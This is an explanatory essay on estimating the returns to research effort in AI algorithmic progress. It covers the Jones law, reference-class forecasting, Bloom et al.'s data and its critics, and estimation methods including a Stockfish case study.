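# Outside-View Estimates of the Returns to Research Effort in AI

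## What is being estimated, and what an outside view is

AI laboratories make their systems more capable partly by using more computing power for training and partly by finding better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computing power. The returns to research effort are how much faster the algorithms would improve if a laboratory had more, faster or better researchers, or more computing power for experiments. The most practical version of the question is how much faster a laboratory's algorithms would improve if its research labour grew 50-fold.

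How AI progress responds to extra research effort has become a practical question because AI systems now do part of the research. A laboratory can run as many copies of a system as its chips allow, so its research labour could grow faster than it could hire people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the resulting loop, in which better AI speeds up the search for better AI. Whether that loop speeds up or slows down depends heavily on how progress responds to extra research. Nobody has yet observed a laboratory's research labour grow 50-fold while everything else stayed the same, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence. One approach is to break AI research into steps and work out what extra labour would do at each. Another is to look at how progress responded to effort in comparable cases, which forecasters call an outside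 view.

### Effort, efficiency and elasticity

Research effort is all the human labour, AI labour and experimental computing power used to find better algorithms in a given period. If a laboratory increased its researchers 50-fold but kept the same chips, many researchers would have to wait to use them, and research effort would grow less than 50-fold. To avoid this complication, labour and computing power grow together in the examples below.

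Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple estimate based on the time needed to train a model to the same text-prediction error rate that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, reached in training. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure A rose 700-fold, doubling about every nine months. They add that a fuller measure would also cover what models can do on real tasks and account for improvements that save more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

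An elasticity is the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs unchanged. If one per cent more research effort makes progress half a per cent faster, the elasticity is 0.5. For a power function such as Y = X^a, the elasticity equals the exponent a at every point, so an elasticity measured from a small change also applies to a large one. With a = 0.5, a 50-fold increase in the input multiplies the output by the square root of 50, or about seven. But if the elasticity is not constant, the response to one per cent more researchers may be a poor guide to the response to 50 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume constant elasticities, since a feedback loop can weaken as a scarce input begins to limit it.

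### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates of research returns rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, so a value of 0.3 means A is growing by 30 per cent a year. On the right, I is research effort at that moment, θ is a constant that sets the scale, and the other two symbols are the economic parameters.

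- λ, the crowding exponent, is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to effort at the same moment. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate. Below 1, researchers duplicate or obstruct each other's work and the rate rises by less.
- β, the difficulty exponent, sets how fast further proportional improvements get harder to find as A rises. At β = 1, a doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort can sustain.

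If β and λ are both zero, A grows at the rate θ whatever anyone spends. If β is zero and λ is 1, a research staff of constant size produces steady exponential growth, as in the model the economist Paul Romer published in 1990. A negative β would mean that discoveries make later ones so much easier that a constant staff would produce ever faster growth. The historical studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, of traditional industries and of software, instead point to a β above zero, in which case holding the growth rate steady takes an ever larger research effort.

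A 50-fold increase in research effort initially multiplies the growth rate by 50^λ, because A has not yet changed. That factor is 50 if λ is 1, about 7 if λ is 0.5, and about 3.2 if λ is 0.3. As A then rises, A^(−β) shrinks and the growth rate falls back.

How far A gets before the extra pace has gone depends on the ratio of the two exponents. To see where the ratio comes from, suppose that effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, g_I and g_A. The left side of the equation is then constant, so A^(−β)I^λ on the right must be constant too. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

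λg_I − βg_A = 0, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

Economists call this ratio r the returns to research effort. It is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of effort along a steady growth path. If effort grows by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 30 per cent, r is 1.5. The ratio is appealing because it can be estimated from two growth rates, without knowing λ or β separately. Erdil and colleagues consider the law appropriate wherever exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. They recommend simply dividing the growth rates only for rough work, because this can mislead when growth has not been steady.

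Suppose the laboratory's effort jumps 50-fold and then stays level. The growth rate of A returns to its old value once A has risen by a factor of 50^r, which is about 7 for r = 0.5, 50 for r = 1 and 2,500 for r = 2. The exponent λ still affects the timing. Suppose two laboratories both have r = 1, and their algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year before the jump. If λ and β are both 1, the 50-fold gain in A takes about 17 months. If they are both 0.3, it takes about 40 months. So even a good estimate of r does not determine how much faster algorithms would improve. That also depends on λ, which cannot be inferred from a ratio of growth rates.

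### What a doubling of cumulative effort buys

The same law links A to all the effort that a field has ever put in. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation by separating the variables and integrating from a time t₁ to a later time t₂:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

When λ = 1, the integral is the total effort between the two dates. If A's starting level is low enough to neglect, A^β is proportional to cumulative effort, so A is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β. This power equals r because λ = 1. Doubling cumulative effort therefore multiplies A by 2^r.

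| r | β (with λ = 1) | Gain in A from doubling cumulative effort | Cost of each doubling of A, relative to the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 1.41 times |

Returns diminish in every row, including the row where r is 2. In that row, if one doubling of A takes 100 researcher-years, the next takes 141 and the one after that 200. An r above 1 therefore doesn't mean that research is getting easier. Returns diminish whenever β is above zero, and r is above 1 if β is also smaller than λ.

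The shortcut of neglecting the starting level works when A^β has grown far beyond its value at the start of the record. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether this has happened without already knowing β.

Once AI systems do the research and each doubling of A doubles research effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. A real laboratory has other inputs and feedback loops, so the full condition for self-sustaining acceleration has more terms.

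### Where the outside view comes from

The idea of an outside view began in the psychology of planning. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information used in forecasting. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information concerns outcomes in similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and that this leads to what they named the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers, for example, keep underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines.

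Their explanation is partly arithmetical. A project finishes on schedule only if nothing goes wrong, and each particular mishap looks unlikely. But if a project has ten independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of running to time, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 per cent. People who study the steps one by one tend to miss this, but an estimate based on how long such projects usually last accounts for it automatically, because past durations include the delays.

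In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how much longer they would need, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or needed more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he had not connected it with the project. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. He claims only that a well-chosen class of cases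 shows roughly where the answer lies.

The 1977 report used the terms "internal" and "external" approach. The names "inside view" and "outside view" came later. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Dan Lovallo remembers coining them with Kahneman in about 1993, though Kahneman credits himself and Tversky. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced overoptimistic forecasts to an inside view that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. They argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past.

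An outside view can still use what is known about the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases, and then moving towards the expert's own estimate only as far as such estimates are likely to be reliable. If books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and the correlation between such forecasts and actual sales is about 0.6, then the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. They suggested this procedure to improve practice but had not tested it systematically.

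### Outside views and direct analysis of AI research

Direct analysis of the 50-fold question starts from how AI research works. An analyst might list what researchers do (propose ideas, write code, wait for training runs, read the results) and ask which of these extra labour would shorten. If waiting for runs took up half of every project and no amount of labour could shorten it, unlimited labour would at most double the pace. An experiment that gave some teams more researchers or more chips would also count as direct analysis. An outside view instead bases its estimate on what happened to progress in other fields, or earlier in AI, as effort grew.

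A direct analysis may miss a bottleneck or a way around one. An outside view accounts for such factors without anyone having to identify them, but only if the comparison cases share them, and disputes are often entirely about whether they do. Kahneman and Tversky's evidence for the planning fallacy concerns completion times and costs, where inside views err towards optimism, so it does not show that direct analyses of AI research overestimate the returns. Their formula for combining direct and outside-view evidence requires an estimate of how well similar forecasts predict outcomes. Forecasters can calculate this from past forecasts and results where records exist, and otherwise must judge it subjectively. Direct analyses of AI research have hardly any such record, so the weight to give each kind of evidence remains a matter of judgment.

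An outside view also needs comparable cases, and AI research may not have any. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are essentially unique, and gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example. But they also noticed that changing the units can reveal a reference class for a problem that seemed to have none. The costs of two novel technologies may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which their projects overran their budgets can sensibly be compared. The ratio r allows a similar comparison for research. A chess program's playing strength can't be compared directly with the yield of a wheat field, but the number of doublings in output per doubling of effort is a pure number in both fields, so it can be compared across them, although this does not make the fields alike.

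*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that people should drop the term and name the procedure they are using. Kokotajlo had noticed people, himself included, applying "outside view" to many different things, including computing frequencies in a reference class, extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and even dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only roughly a fifth of uses involved reference classes. Reference classes had earned a good reputation in forecasting research, and he argued that other methods were
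 benefiting from it without having earned it. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

One reviewer of the post thought the lists were coherent, since outside methods involve looking for patterns and inside methods involve looking at mechanisms. Another called a permanent ban on the term too absolute. Kokotajlo stood by the ban. He allowed that something might unite the lists, but saw no good evidence that it affected how far to trust a forecast. He seems right about that, but the term can still be used as a loose heading as long as each estimate is labelled with its method.

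Three methods matter for the returns to research effort:

- Reference classes: take r from other research fields and treat AI as one more member of the set.
- Extrapolation of a field's own record: take the past growth of effort and efficiency in AI and assume that the relation between them will hold.
- Analogy: reason from a single case that resembles the one in question, such as an imagined laboratory with a fraction of the present staff.

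Kokotajlo describes analogy as a reference class with lower standards, in which the sample can be small and the resemblance weak. By that definition, some estimates called reference classes are closer to analogies, because they rest on a handful of fields that have usable data but don't closely resemble AI. He also rejects the argument that forecasters must rely on outside views of artificial general intelligence because nobody has seen it arrive. He calls this exactly backwards, since the method would work far better if there had been many past arrivals to count. Outside views of a 50-fold rise in research labour would likewise work far better if there had been many past cases.

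## Choose the comparison fields and decide what to count

An outside view of AI research has to use evidence from fields that differ from it in known ways. Four kinds of record are available: the productivity of a whole economy, single technologies such as computer chips, software other than AI, and machine learning's own past. The choice of record can move the estimate of r from one side of 1 to the other, as can the method of counting researchers within a single field.

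### What speaks for each class

Economists usually measure an economy's technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. TFP is an attractive comparison for AI research mainly because it is broad, covering both the lines of research that run out and the new ones that open up. AI may progress in the same way, with new approaches replacing exhausted ones. But TFP is only distantly related to algorithms, and it changes with recessions and management as well as with research.

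Researchers are easier to match to the thing they improve when they work on a single technology. Chips are the closest comparison to AI because engineers use computers to design better computers. But a single technology can come close to running out of improvements while the wider field moves on to something else.

Other software is an even closer comparison. Analysts can measure progress in a chess engine by the computing power it saves, just as they do for AI algorithms. But the tasks are narrow and the teams are often small.

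Machine learning's own past is a comparison with the right people, methods and equipment. Using it is strictly an extrapolation, and the record is short, but it avoids a serious mismatch in capital intensity. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021. They estimated that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's AI, would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current US research in science and engineering. American universities spend only about 6 per cent of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment and software. The record of a field that spends nearly everything on people is weak evidence of what happens when the number of researchers grows but the number of chips does not.

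Fields also differ in how much they gain once machines do part of the research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) attributes the difference to the share of research tasks that AI can perform, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. In Jones's model, a small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of research spending. If a field spends a tenth of its budget on machines, making them 10 per cent better speeds up its progress by about 1 per cent. Two fields with the same historical r could therefore respond very differently to AI.

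### What Bloom and colleagues counted

The best-known evidence on single technologies comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a field's output divided by its effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries would not count as more research. Constant research productivity corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1 in the Jones law.

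For chips, the output was the number of transistors on a processor. It doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Maintaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold.

In agriculture, Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked at yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Their preliminary draft (2017) put the fall in research productivity for seed yields at about 5 per cent a year. In medicine, they measured the years of life that people gained as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. Research productivity dropped by factors of between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure of research. According to MIT Sloan, however, productivity in cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and the economists suggest that ideas in some areas get easier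 to find before they get harder.

They also examined the whole US economy, in case new industries were making up for exhausted old ones. Effective research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth slowed from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent a year. Together these imply a 41-fold fall in research productivity.

In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, the economists say they chose cases mainly by whether they could get data on both the output and the research behind it. They had also considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, solar panels, genome sequencing and the price of light. The price of light fell because of better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other advances, and they could not construct a research series that covered them all. The remaining cases are therefore technologies with a long record and a research community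 that someone could at least try to count. Nobody knows whether the missing fields had higher or lower returns. The sample probably under-represents fields that drew heavily on discoveries made elsewhere, and AI may be such a field.

### Whether they counted the right people

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argued that many of the people in the chip count had little to do with making transistors smaller. The count includes Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but leave manufacturing to other companies. An employee of two of the firms in the data told them that much of the work there goes into sensors, power supplies and radio components, where transistor density often doesn't matter.

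They then tested how far the 18-fold increase could shrink. Bloom and colleagues had calculated a narrower figure of 8, which left out research unrelated to semiconductors. If the number of other uses for semiconductors had doubled, the increase would be 4-fold. If the best engineers had also left for software and the average researcher now produced a quarter as many ideas, there would be no increase. If ageing companies had also become twice as slow to use ideas, chip ideas would have become easier to find.

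Only the first of these steps is based on data. The others are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as a hypothetical. They find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. In a reply printed with the essay, the four economists ask whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on chip density in 1975 as in 2005. Their reply is a good argument about the direction of the trend, but it doesn't show how large the trend is, which we need to estimate r.

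The point about talent is harder to dismiss than the rest. Dividing spending by wages corrects for ability only if researchers are paid in proportion to what they produce. Guzey and colleagues note that Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a four-year degree earned about $20,500. If ten such people leave a field and a thousand ordinary engineers replace them, measured effort rises steeply even though the field may have gained nothing.

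### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and outside views drawn from different classes can contradict each other. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky faced this problem in 2008, when they debated whether a single AI project could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world.

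In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson compared AI with earlier changes in the pace of economic growth. He estimated that the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years in the age of hunting, that farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. Hanson took the possibility of acceleration seriously, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together rather than a single project to take over, because farming and industry had spread far beyond the groups that began them.

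Yudkowsky drew on other cases, including the evolution of the human brain, and set them out at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the way natural selection works had not changed much when it produced it, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. This suggested to Yudkowsky that returns to better minds had not dropped off sharply, which left room for one system to pull far ahead.

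He also discussed chess programs, whose ratings climbed fairly steadily while computers became exponentially faster. This can look like diminishing returns, because each equal gain in rating took a multiple of the computing power. But the rating scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by ten, so it can also look like steady returns. Two people who agreed that chess was the right comparison could still disagree about whether returns had diminished.

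Neither man's main comparison yields a value of r, because Hanson had only two transitions to generalise from and natural selection has no research staff to count. Their underlying disagreement was about whether advanced AI is more like a new sector of the economy or a new kind of mind. Answering that requires the kind of argument about how AI works that an outside view was supposed to avoid.

### The argument that every field slows down

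One way around the problem is to use all fields at once, as From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* does. It argues that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, so the chance that AI will improve itself almost without limit within weeks is far below 0.01 per cent. The essay also addresses the objection that AI is special because it helps to improve itself. It replies that microscopes and particle accelerators also help scientists do better science, and companies reinvest what they earn from their inventions, yet none of these produces indefinite growth.

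Part of this argument holds up. Growth in chip density stayed level while research effort rose 18-fold. Under the Jones law, if extra effort helps at all, this can happen only if β is above zero or the scale constant θ fell. A fall in θ would mean that research institutions got worse. Guzey and colleagues leave that explanation open, but it might not apply to AI laboratories. Still, research productivity fell in chips, crops, medicine and the US economy, and the natural explanation is a β above zero.

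The evidence that every field slows down is compatible with an r above or below 1. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times while the number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of roughly 5, in a field that economists cite as a prime example of diminishing returns. The same arithmetic gives an r well under 1 for the US economy, where effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year and TFP grew much more slowly. Erdil and colleagues have since re-analysed US productivity data with better statistical methods.

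Past fields also differ from AI in where their researchers came from. Better microscopes make biologists more productive without adding to their number. Past fields expanded their staff by hiring, at a pace that budgets and universities allowed. Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2, and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With a constant staff, the next three doublings take about 17, 24 and 34 months. If instead each doubling of A also doubles the research staff, because the staff consists of AI systems, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. So even if every field of the first kind slowed down, we couldn't infer from that whether a field of the second kind would.

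The second sequence can't continue for ever, because its terms add up to about 41 months, after which A would be infinite. A shortage of computing power or some other limit must intervene first. This is a good reason to doubt unlimited improvement within weeks, as the essay does, but it doesn't justify the essay's figure of 0.01 per cent. Laplace's standard rule for events that have never happened puts the chance of a first occurrence after n failures at 1/(n + 2). Reaching 0.01 per cent would therefore take about 10,000 independent fields that each had the opportunity to produce their own researchers and failed to take off. The essay also relied on AI being nowhere near doing research by itself, but AI systems have since taken over part of the work.

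### Who and what counts as effort

Erdil and colleagues show that an estimate can depend heavily on where someone draws the boundary of a field. For chess engines, the relevant effort might include only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. When a field is young, the narrow group often grows much faster than the broad one because it starts from almost nothing.

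Suppose, with invented numbers, that the efficiency of some kind of software doubles six times in ten years. Over the same period, the leading projects grow from 10 people to 640, and the wider field grows from 1,000 to 4,000. Pay per person rises fourfold, so the leading projects' spending rises 256-fold. As these projects expand, the average ability of their staff halves.

| Measure of effort | Growth over ten years | Doublings of effort | r |
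|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by the leading projects | 256-fold | 8 | 0.75 |
| Staff of the leading projects | 64-fold | 6 | 1 |
| The same staff, adjusted for ability | 32-fold | 5 | 1.2 |
| Everyone in the wider field | 4-fold | 2 | 3 |

Every row covers the same software, and every count is accurate. Moving from the wide count to the narrow one cuts r from 3 to 1 because the narrow group grew faster. Counting spending instead gives an even lower r unless the analyst first adjusts for rising pay.

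A narrower count can grow more slowly than a broader one. When Bloom and colleagues restricted their count of chip research effort to semiconductor research, the increase fell from 18-fold to 8-fold, which would raise r from about 5 to about 7. Their 2017 draft, which covered the same chips over roughly the same period, put the increase at more than 75-fold, which would make r about 3.5.

Progress can also come from outside the field. The chess engine Stockfish jumped in efficiency in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks, which had been developed mostly by people who weren't working on chess engines. A count of Stockfish contributors leaves out that outside work. If neighbouring fields supplied two of the six doublings in the invented example, the leading projects produced only four themselves, and r on the staff count drops from 1 to 0.67. Counting only people similarly attributes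 to them any progress that came from extra computing power for experiments.

Ideally, an analyst would try several counts and keep the one with which the Jones law fits the record most closely. Erdil and colleagues found that this often fails because no measure of effort fits the record significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Nobody believes that assumption, so the result mostly shows how little we can learn from these records. The analyst then has to choose a count by judging who could have caused the progress.

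### What counts as progress

The value of r also depends on the quantity chosen as A. Halving the width of every transistor fits four times as many on a chip of the same size. An engineer who measured progress by width would record half as many doublings as one who counted transistors, and would get an r of about 2.6 instead of about 5. Judging whether self-improving AI would speed up or slow down requires a unit in which doubling A doubles the research that AI systems can do. The amount of training compute saved comes much closer to this than transistor density or crop yield does.

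Life expectancy is a worse comparison field because it has risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured medical output in years of life, although they had measured chips and crops in percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing between amounts and percentages can determine the result. If each new chip idea added a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips would have risen about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that they were asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They said it certainly is if even linear growth takes exponentially more research.

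That reply defends their main conclusion, but it doesn't provide an r for medicine. Erdil and colleagues suggest taking the exponential of a series that rises in a straight line, such as life expectancy, to make it fit the Jones law. But then measuring life expectancy in decades instead of years divides r by ten, so comparing medicine's r with 1 isn't meaningful. Medicine can still count as evidence that a constant research effort produces smaller gains over time.

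TFP raises a different problem because economists infer it from a model rather than observe it. Its growth depends on how they estimate workers' skills, what share of output they attribute to capital, and whether they allow for resources ending up in the wrong firms. Charles Jones has used a version that makes this last allowance, which leaves less growth for ideas to explain and so lowers r. Guzey and colleagues point out that US TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years, so it would be odd to conclude that research had gone backwards. Such swings in TFP matter less over many decades, but a short stretch of data is close to useless for this purpose.

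### A checklist for choosing a class

- Fix the unit of A before looking at any results. If the question is whether AI research would feed on itself, a doubling of A has to mean a doubling of research capacity.
- Prefer fields that spend their money as AI laboratories do, with a large share going on equipment.
- Count everyone who could have caused the measured progress, then repeat the calculation with a narrower and a wider count and report all the results.
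- Look for progress that came from neighbouring fields or from better machines, and don't credit it to the field's own researchers.
- Name the fields that dropped out for lack of data, and say which way their absence might push the estimate.
- Work out r for at least two classes. If the values fall on opposite sides of 1, give the range and the reason for trusting one class more, and don't average them.

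## Calculate the returns from the historical record

After choosing a field and a measure of effort, an analyst has two series, one for effort and one for efficiency. Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating r from them. The quickest is to divide one growth rate by the other. Linear regression and maximum likelihood need many readings of both series, and in principle they recover λ and β separately. Bayesian estimation builds on the same calculation as maximum likelihood but uses explicit prior assumptions where data are missing, so it can run on a single growth rate.

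### Divide the growth rates

The formula r = g_A/g_I needs only the average growth rate of each series. From 1948 to 2014, US total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so

r ≈ 1.41 / 5.15 ≈ 0.27

At that value, productivity rises by about 21 per cent when research effort doubles. Bloom and colleagues had estimated 0.32 with a variant of this method. They assumed that λ was 1 and compared the fall in research productivity with the rise in A, which gave a β of about 3.1. Erdil and colleagues advise against this variant because it is prone to error, although they estimate the bias here at only a few per cent.

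Division is exact when both series grow at steady rates. It also works fairly well when effort rises unevenly, as long as effort never falls and λ is large. Progress between two dates depends on the sum of I^λ over the years. When λ is large, the most recent years dominate that sum, so effort at the end of the period is a good proxy for everything before it. When λ is small, the early years count for almost as much as the late ones, and a field can advance a long way simply because its researchers keep working. In the extreme case, where a team of constant size improves its software every year, effort has grown by zero per cent and division gives an infinite r.

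An analyst who knows λ can correct for this by replacing effort at the two dates with accumulated effort:

(A(t₂)/A(t₁))^β ≈ ∫ I^λ dt up to t₂ ÷ ∫ I^λ dt up to t₁

Both integrals start at a time when A^β was negligible. Suppose that λ is 1 and that a team of 20 has worked for five years, for a total of 100 researcher-years. Over the next ten years the team grows evenly to 40 people, adding 300 researcher-years, and its software becomes 16 times as efficient. Dividing four doublings of efficiency by one doubling of staff gives an r of 4. But accumulated effort has doubled twice, from 100 to 400 researcher-years, so the corrected r is 2.

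### Regress the pace of progress on effort

Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns it into a straight-line relation, which ordinary regression can estimate:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I + error

The analyst divides the record into short intervals and calculates the growth rate of A in each. The analyst then regresses the logarithm of that growth rate on the logarithm of A at the start of the interval and the logarithm of average effort during it, which gives coefficients of −β and λ, respectively. Including the intercept, the regression has three unknowns, so it needs at least three intervals, a fourth to allow for random error, and many more for a useful estimate.

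The intervals have to be short, because the formula treats effort as constant within each one. Efficiency also has to rise in every interval, since zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use regression on it. Longer intervals would smooth over the falls, but effort would vary too much within each one. Erdil and colleagues recommend the method mainly as a first pass and as a benchmark for more elaborate models.

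No method can estimate λ and β separately if effort and efficiency both grow at perfectly steady rates. Every pair of exponents with the ratio λ/β = g_A/g_I then fits equally well, so the record fixes only r. At the US growth rates, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 fits perfectly, as does a λ of 0.1 with a β of 0.37. Setting both to zero fits too, in which case productivity grows by 1.41 per cent a year regardless of the number of researchers. Another century of the same steady growth would not help to choose between these, but a boom or a collapse in research funding would, because we could see whether the pace of progress changed in response.

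The US series come close to this worst case. The correlation between the logarithms of productivity and research effort is about 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective sample size for estimating λ and β separately by 1 − ρ², which is about 0.05 here. The 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on the two exponents as three observations would if the series were uncorrelated. The estimate of r does not lose precision in this way.

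### Fit a model that allows for luck

Maximum likelihood starts from a version of the Jones law that includes chance. The version that Erdil and colleagues fitted to US productivity is

dA/A = θA^(−β)I^λ dt + σA^(−β/2)I^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the familiar law. In the second, dW is a step in a random walk and σ sets how much luck matters. If extra effort makes research run four times as fast, average progress quadruples but the typical random swing only doubles, as four times as many coin tosses double the typical gap between heads and tails.

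For any trial values of θ, β, λ and σ, a computer can calculate the probability of each observed change in A. It multiplies these probabilities together and searches for the values that make the product largest. The model can fit a year of falling productivity because it allows for bad luck.

This is the best of the four methods when data are plentiful and the model is right. But modeling luck poorly can bias the estimates, and there is little theory to guide how to model it. Researchers working at the same time might share good and bad luck, or each might have their own. Erdil and colleagues show that the seemingly small choice between these assumptions substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

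For the United States, the best fit has a β of 5.42 and a λ of 1.33, which makes r about 0.25. The standard errors are large, at 2.51 for β and 0.82 for λ. Erdil and colleagues also repeated the fit on 100 bootstrap samples, which are artificial variants of the record that show how much an estimate varies by chance. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six samples, the median r is 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. With them, the standard error of r is 17.4, because r is λ divided by β and becomes enormous when β is close to zero.

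### What it means that λ could be zero

Erdil and colleagues then tested whether the US record could rule out a λ of zero, and found that it could not. The p-value was 0.13, so if effort had no influence, chance alone would produce evidence at least this strong about 13 per cent of the time. Counting the negative values in the bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is also above the usual threshold of 0.05.

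The best estimate of λ is 1.33, and the range within two standard errors is about −0.3 to 3. The record is compatible with research having no effect, a proportional effect or a much larger one, so it does not show that research is useless.

Because the test failed, the estimate of r depends on an assumption from outside the data, that λ is well above zero. Anyone willing to make that assumption gets a fairly precise r of about 0.25 and the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues accept that a reader who rejects it could reasonably dismiss both. They add that a good fit would have lent some support to Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort, and that the lack of one strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticisms of that measure.

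The test bears on two claims at once: that research drives productivity, and that this series, investment in intellectual property divided by wages, measures the relevant research. The second claim seems much weaker. It is hard to believe that 66 years of research contributed nothing to American productivity, but the series could easily be a poor measure of what did contribute. So 0.25 is a reasonable figure for r in the US economy if the series is roughly right, though it is hard to tell from the record whether it is.

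### The Stockfish study

The chess engine Stockfish offers a much better record. It is open-source software, and since 2013 its developers have measured how much each round of changes improved its play. They express the gain in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. Erdil and colleagues needed to know how much computing power each gain was worth, so they used the project's own measurements of how much stronger Stockfish plays when it has more time to think. A gain of ΔE points corresponds to multiplying efficiency by

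exp(ΔE / 142.987)

About 99 Elo points therefore count as one doubling of hardware speed. A version 198 points stronger than an earlier one performs like the earlier version on hardware four times as fast.

They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers play games to check whether a proposed change helps. They had daily readings of effort and 255 readings of efficiency. They fitted nearly the same model as for US productivity, but allowed for sudden upward jumps like the one neural networks caused in 2020.

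| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

All three standard errors are small compared with the US ones. The number of tests did not rise in step with efficiency, so the record has the variation needed to separate λ from β. A λ of zero fits significantly worse, with a p-value of about 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the readings and used it to predict the rest. The later readings were about 16 times as probable under the version in which effort matters as under the version in which it doesn't. This is a modest advantage, and they warn that a different specification could overturn it.

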